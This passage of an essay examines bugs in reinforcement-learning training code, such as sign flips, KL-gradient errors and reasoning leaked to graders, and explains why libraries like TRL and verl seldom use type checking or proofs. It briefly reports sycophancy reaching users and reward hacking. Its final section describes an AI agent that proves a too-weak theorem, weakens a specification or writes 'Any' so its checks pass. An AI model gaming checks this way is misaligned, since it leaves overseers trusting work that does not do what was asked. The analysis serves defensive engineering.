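People who worry about implementation bugs can point to cases at leading companies, including the GPT-2 sign flip and the leaks of hidden reasoning to graders. Their best argument is that an optimizer makes a model better at whatever the code rewards, so the same bug becomes more dangerous as models improve. A reversed reward led GPT-2 to write obscene text, but it could lead a capable agent with access to a company's computers to do serious damage.

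Sceptics reply that such a gross error would be obvious in the model's output long before it became dangerous. In a forum discussion of the GPT-2 bug, one participant estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI system trained from scratch on a negated objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed.

That estimate only partly fits current practice, because preference training starts with a model that already knows a great deal. The same participant thought a sign error would be a more plausible danger if developers inserted a goal into a capable system that took it literally, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Current training falls between these two cases. The model is capable from the start, but its behaviour changes gradually over many updates, so people have time to read samples.

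Reading samples works less well for subtle bugs, because ordinary answers can look fine even when the KL gradient is wrong or the grader reads the chain of thought. People can also sense that something is wrong with a model's answers and release the model anyway, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

The sceptics' stronger argument is that nobody can write down exactly what makes a response good. Every reward is therefore an approximation, and a better optimiser will find more of its flaws. Correct code doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse by optimising a bad reward more efficiently. On this view, researchers should spend their limited time on better objectives and leave bugs to ordinary software engineering.

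Developers know their rewards are imperfect and rely on other code to limit the harm. The KL penalty, for example, is supposed to keep the policy away from strange responses that a reward model may overrate. An error in its gradient weakens that protection and can make a tolerable flaw in the reward serious.

Bugs also make it harder to learn which objectives work. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* points out that a run can collapse because of poor settings, a badly specified reward, reward hacking, or a mismatch between training and inference probabilities. A team that can't rule out a mismatch may abandon a good objective or keep a bad one. Ordinary engineering can't be relied on to remove every bug that matters for alignment, because companies have the strongest incentive to fix those that lower test scores or annoy customers.

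The publicly known harms still support the sceptics. GPT-4o's sycophancy reached users, whereas the GPT-2 bug affected only an experiment, and nobody has shown that the KL bug in TRL harmed a released model. But the public record is skewed, because any user can notice flattery, while only people with access to private training code can find bugs in it. The clearest case against the sceptics is the leak of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to its graders, which apparently made the model harder to monitor.

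## What stands in the way of adoption?

Mypy and property-based testing are free and more than ten years old, and ordinary software projects use both. But the main open libraries for preference training make little use of either to check their loss functions.

### What the libraries check

Of TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, verl has done the most to adopt type checking. In July 2025, the contributor frrad (2025) added mypy to verl's pre-commit checks, but only for the loss-function module. By May 2026, verl's settings silenced mypy errors in all but five groups of files, which cover the algorithm settings, the losses and the reward code.

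Even there, the check is weak because the settings tell mypy not to analyse imported code outside the files it is checking. It therefore treats everything imported from PyTorch, including `torch.Tensor`, as `Any`, and a string could replace a tensor in a loss function without mypy reporting an error. Stricter settings alone wouldn't catch swapped arguments of the same type. As of July 2026, verl's interface for policy losses gave the old log-probabilities, the new ones, the advantages and the mask the same type and distinguished them only in comments.

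In its template for proposed changes, the verl project asks contributors to run experiments and show results, such as training curves, for changes that automated tests can't cover, like a new algorithm. Those curves often look normal even when the code has a silent bug.

In the months after version 1.0 appeared in March 2026, TRL's repository had automated tests and a code formatter, but no mypy settings and no automated type checking. Swapped code would pass its DPO test from August 2025.

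The May 2026 guide to OpenRLHF doesn't mention type checking, though the project may use it elsewhere. The guide's example of a user-written reward function takes three lists of strings: the full text of each prompt and response, the prompts alone, and the correct answers. Because all three have the same type, a type checker couldn't tell them apart. If a response includes the model's reasoning, the reward function receives that too, as plain text. Adding a type such as `Visible` would require changing this interface and every reward function written for it.

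NVIDIA's NeMo RL library goes a little further by listing the required inputs of its policy loss by name. A type checker can then detect a missing input, but the advantages and the previous log-probabilities are still plain tensors.

### Types that nobody has to obey

PEP 484, the proposal that introduced Python's type hints, ruled out ever making them mandatory. In a 2024 survey by Meta, Microsoft and JetBrains, 88% of more than 1,000 respondents said they always or often used them anyway. The respondents were volunteers, so people who care about types were probably overrepresented.

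*The Evolution of Type Annotations in Python* (Di Grazia and Pradel, 2022) studied 9,655 public projects and found type errors in 78.3% of the commits it checked. Programmers evidently write many type annotations for readers and code editors without making sure that a type checker accepts them.

When the change to verl turned on mypy, the checker reported that a loss function read settings missing from the class named in its annotation. The code worked because the function received a different, more flexible kind of object. The contributor first replaced the wrong type with `Any`, which Google's automated reviewer flagged as undermining the purpose of the change. A maintainer then asked for a type that allowed either kind of object.

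When the contributor tried to add the missing settings to the class instead, the maintainer objected that they already existed elsewhere and that moving them could break other people's training recipes. The maintainer also said that restructuring them wasn't a high priority and didn't need to be combined with setting up mypy. The contributor withdrew that part. The decision was sensible for a library with many users, but it shows how an inaccurate annotation can survive because correcting it risks breaking code that works.

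Older projects have a larger backlog. PyTorch Lightning's *Improve typing coverage (4/n)* lists 55 files the developers excluded from mypy so that their automated checks would pass. Three earlier requests for better typing had gone stale. In the discussion of *a call for better type hints in ai safety tooling*, a commenter says the hints in TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, are frequently wrong. The commenter had considered fixing them but worried about overwhelming the maintainer with low-value changes.

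### Shapes that depend on the data

A type checker works before the program runs, when response lengths are still unknown. Variables such as $b$ and $t$ can stand for the unknown sizes, but they help less with *packing*, which many libraries use to avoid wasting computation on padding.

The earlier batch has one response of 2 tokens and one of 8. Padding stores it as a table with 2 rows and 8 columns, leaving 6 of the 16 entries empty. Packing puts the 10 real tokens in a single row and stores the boundaries (0, 2 and 10) in a separate list. This removes the response axis, so neither jaxtyping nor a library with named axes can check that the code averages over the right axis.

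If a bug moves the middle boundary from 2 to 3, every array keeps its shape. The first response's average loss falls from 1.0 to 0.833 because the average now includes a token from the second response. The mean of the two responses' averages falls from 0.75 to 0.667. A dependent type could require the boundaries to increase and end at 10, but the wrong list meets both conditions. To reject it, the program would also have to carry evidence of where each response ended.

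Types also offer less protection once data reaches the graphics processor (GPU). Liger implements its fast losses in Triton, a language for GPU routines. A Triton routine receives an array's memory address and the distance between its rows, but no axis names or labels such as `Reward`. If that distance is wrong, the routine reads the wrong numbers.

Developers have good reason to keep such routines, because they save memory. For 8 responses of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the table of scores for every possible next token takes about 17 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. These routines can compute the loss in pieces without storing the whole table. TorchLean's fully proved arithmetic is far too slow to replace them, so in practice developers would have to put types around the routines and test their output against slower versions.

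### Many losses and few fixed ideas

According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the library implements more than 75 training methods. Users often choose among them through settings. For example, Hugging Face's *Releases* describes adding a loss called CISPO, which users select with `loss_type="cispo"`.

OpenRLHF's guide lists six ways to estimate advantages, two policy losses, and three corrections for the mismatch between the generator and the trainer. Users can also choose no correction, which makes $6\times2\times4=48$ combinations, not counting choices about the KL penalty. A seventh way to estimate advantages would add eight more. The TRL bug that applied a whole-response ratio to a per-token penalty appeared only in certain combinations, so specifying each option separately would not be enough.

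Cerebras, which makes AI chips, uses a type declaration to limit its DPO loss to "sigmoid", "hinge", "ipo" or "dpop". A type checker can reject a misspelled name, but it can't check whether each name is matched to the right formula.

Hugging Face argues against building much structure into TRL, its post-training library. Reward models were essential to PPO, became optional with DPO, and returned in a different form when GRPO began to use programs as graders. Any abstraction designed around the original reward model would have been outdated after each of these changes. TRL added a shared `Judge` class for different ways of evaluating outputs, but hardly anyone used it.

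The maintainers therefore avoid shared class hierarchies and accept duplicated code. Large parts of the code for GRPO and a related method, RLOO, match almost line for line. The maintainers say this approach makes the code easier to read and change, and that the duplication stays manageable if they keep the copies closely aligned.

This is a stronger argument against elaborate class structures than against types such as `Reward` and `Loss`, because training continued to raise rewards and lower losses through all these changes. But duplication does add work, since each copy needs its own proofs and annotations, and someone can fix a bug in one trainer and forget the other.

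TorchRL, PyTorch's own reinforcement-learning library, takes the opposite approach. PyTorch's *Common Components* explains that every loss goes through one shared function that applies the mask and combines the results. Every loss would benefit from a proof or careful test of that function, but would also be affected by any mistake in it. By default, the function looks for the mask under several expected names, and if it finds none, it combines the values as if there were no mask. A programmer who gave the mask an unexpected name could include padding in the loss without getting an error message.

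For now, Hugging Face plans to put more effort into warnings during training, such as when the rewards within a group barely differ or when the ratio between the new and old policies strays too far. These warnings would help users catch bad settings, but training a model on reversed rewards might trigger neither.

### Languages that asked people to leave Python

Google began a more ambitious attempt in 2018 with Swift for TensorFlow, which tried to bring machine learning to Swift, a language with compulsory static types. The developers built differentiation into the compiler so that it could reject code that differentiated a function with no derivative.

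In Swift for TensorFlow, the type `Tensor<Float>` recorded only what kind of number a tensor contained, so a shape mismatch caused an error only when the program ran. Users could call Python libraries from Swift, but values from Python had no useful static types. Google archived the project in February 2021 and gave no reason in its closing notice. Most machine-learning code was in Python, so the effort of switching was probably a major reason. Some of the work survives as an experimental feature of the Swift compiler.

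*Getting to the Point* (Paszke, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) described Dex, a research language from Google that included array indices in its types. A table of losses could have the type `Response=>Token=>Float`, meaning that it took a response index and a token index and returned a number. If a programmer defined those as separate index types, using one in place of the other was an error even when both axes had the same length. Programmers wrote explicit loops over the indices, and the compiler turned them into fast parallel code.

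Dex's index types would prevent several of the axis errors described earlier, but Dex remained a research language. Some of its creators also worked on JAX, which has been far more successful. JAX users write Python, and ordinary JAX arrays have no index types.

### Where named axes took hold

Staying in Python hasn't been enough to secure adoption either. PyTorch added named tensors in October 2019, and the feature is still a prototype. Each operation needs a rule for handling dimension names, and if it lacks one, the programmer has to remove the names and restore them afterwards. According to PyTorch's documentation, automatic differentiation ignores names, so the gradients are correct but lose the protection that names provide.

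JAX's developers tried named axes in an experimental function called `xmap`, then removed it in 2024 in favour of a simpler tool for dividing work among processors.

Haliax has been more successful. It is the basis of Levanter, a Stanford training library that the open research project Marin used in 2025 to train language models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Besides preventing mistakes, names in Haliax make it easier to divide arrays among processors. A developer can state once that the `batch` axis should be divided, and the library works out how to split every array that has this axis. Without names, the developer would have to give instructions for individual arrays.

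Penzai, from Google DeepMind, uses axis names for a different purpose, helping people take models apart to study them. An axis called `heads` is easier to find and modify than axis number 2.

In both cases, names save programmers work as they write the code. PyTorch's named tensors required extra work immediately and mainly offered protection against errors that might never occur. The comparison is imperfect, because JAX's functional style also makes it easier to build a new array interface on top. But it suggests that types for objectives would spread faster if they also saved work, such as by labelling logged values correctly or choosing the right divisor for gradient accumulation.

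### Who pays and who benefits

Adding simple types can take little work per bug caught. In the JavaScript study described earlier, Gao and colleagues needed an average of about two pieces of annotation and four to five minutes for each bug that a type checker caught. But they already knew where the bugs were. A library's developers would have to annotate every place where a bug might be, and keep those annotations correct as the code changed.

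Proofs have historically taken far more work. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that proving a small operating-system kernel correct took about 20 person-years, including building tools. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. A DPO loss is much simpler, but even a thousandth of that effort is roughly a working week, and few maintainers of a free library could justify spending that on each of 75 methods.

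Much of the benefit of typing or specifying an objective goes to people other than the developers who do the work. TRL has about 3 million downloads a month, and Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning libraries, build directly on it. The DPO losses in PyTorch's torchtune and from Cerebras are based on TRL's code, and ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.policy_loss_fn* describes a PPO loss as modified from verl's. Catching an error in TRL or verl before somebody copies the code could therefore protect users of other libraries too.

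Copying code between libraries also limits the benefit of typed or formally specified objectives. Torchtune's code refers to one fixed version of TRL, so it doesn't automatically receive later corrections or type annotations. If a developer copies a function without its tests, the new library starts without the protection those tests provided.

Hugging Face has at least accepted some responsibility for these downstream users. It now promises stability for TRL's main trainers and keeps newer methods in an experimental section. It promotes a method when enough people use it to justify maintaining it. That would be a natural time to require a specification, because the method is more settled by then and more people would benefit.

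### When AI writes the code and the proof

AI systems now write a large share of training code, and they have made long proofs much easier to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). In October, Axiom Math announced that it had a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

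Proving that a DPO function matches its formula is a small job compared with these. The old objection that proofs take too much skilled labour is therefore much weaker now, at least for short, self-contained functions.

The harder part is deciding what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n+y^n=z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on that statement centuries before anyone proved it. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reader needs to check only that the formal statement matches the original, however long the proof is. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes many more definitions, but mathematicians had agreed on those beforehand too.

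There is no agreed specification for a GRPO trainer, and developers still choose its divisor and KL penalty. Changing a library's defaults can require a new theorem. AI can rewrite the proof, but a person who understands the purpose of training still has to judge whether the new theorem is the right one.

Until recently, proof was a bigger obstacle than specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote an adequate specification about half the time, but produced a valid proof in fewer than 5% of cases. Now that AI can produce long proofs, the risk is that it proves a statement too weak to matter.

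An AI agent asked to prove a DPO loss correct might prove only that the loss is $\log 2$ when the policy equals its reference, which is also true of code with its inputs swapped. If the agent can also edit the specification, it could make a failed proof succeed by weakening the specification. A Liger contributor did something similar by hand, changing the reference code in Liger's tests to match TRL's faulty KL correction.

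AI-written proofs also make it practical to check a theorem by deliberately adding bugs to the code, as teams can already do with tests. If the AI can still prove the original theorem about the broken code, the theorem is too weak. Repeating this for dozens of bugs would have been far too much work for human provers. The method still can't reveal a mistake that nobody thought to insert.

AI has also changed the case for types. It can add most of the annotations, so authors spend less of their own time on them. Types also give coding agents quick feedback. *a call for better type hints in ai safety tooling* cites Blinn and colleagues (2024), who found that language models complete code better with help from a type checker. The post also argues that types make AI-written code easier for people to review.

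In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues prevented models from writing TypeScript that would break the type rules. This cut compilation errors by more than half, but the number of programs that worked correctly rose by only a few percent. Most of the programs that newly compiled must therefore still have failed to do what the task required. Current models make fewer elementary type errors than the ones tested, so an even larger share of their remaining mistakes are probably errors in what the code does rather than in its types.

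Type checking could create false confidence, mainly because mypy checks almost nothing about the loss formula. A reviewer who sees that a program passes mypy may read the loss less carefully. An agent told to remove every type error can write `Any`, as the human contributor to verl first did, or turn a rejected value into an accepted one with `Reward(-r.value)`. Nobody seems to have measured how often either shortcut is used in preference-training code, or whether passing a type check makes reviewers less careful. Both shortcuts are visible in the code, so a project could require a person to approve each new `Any` and each new place where code labels a bare number `Reward`.
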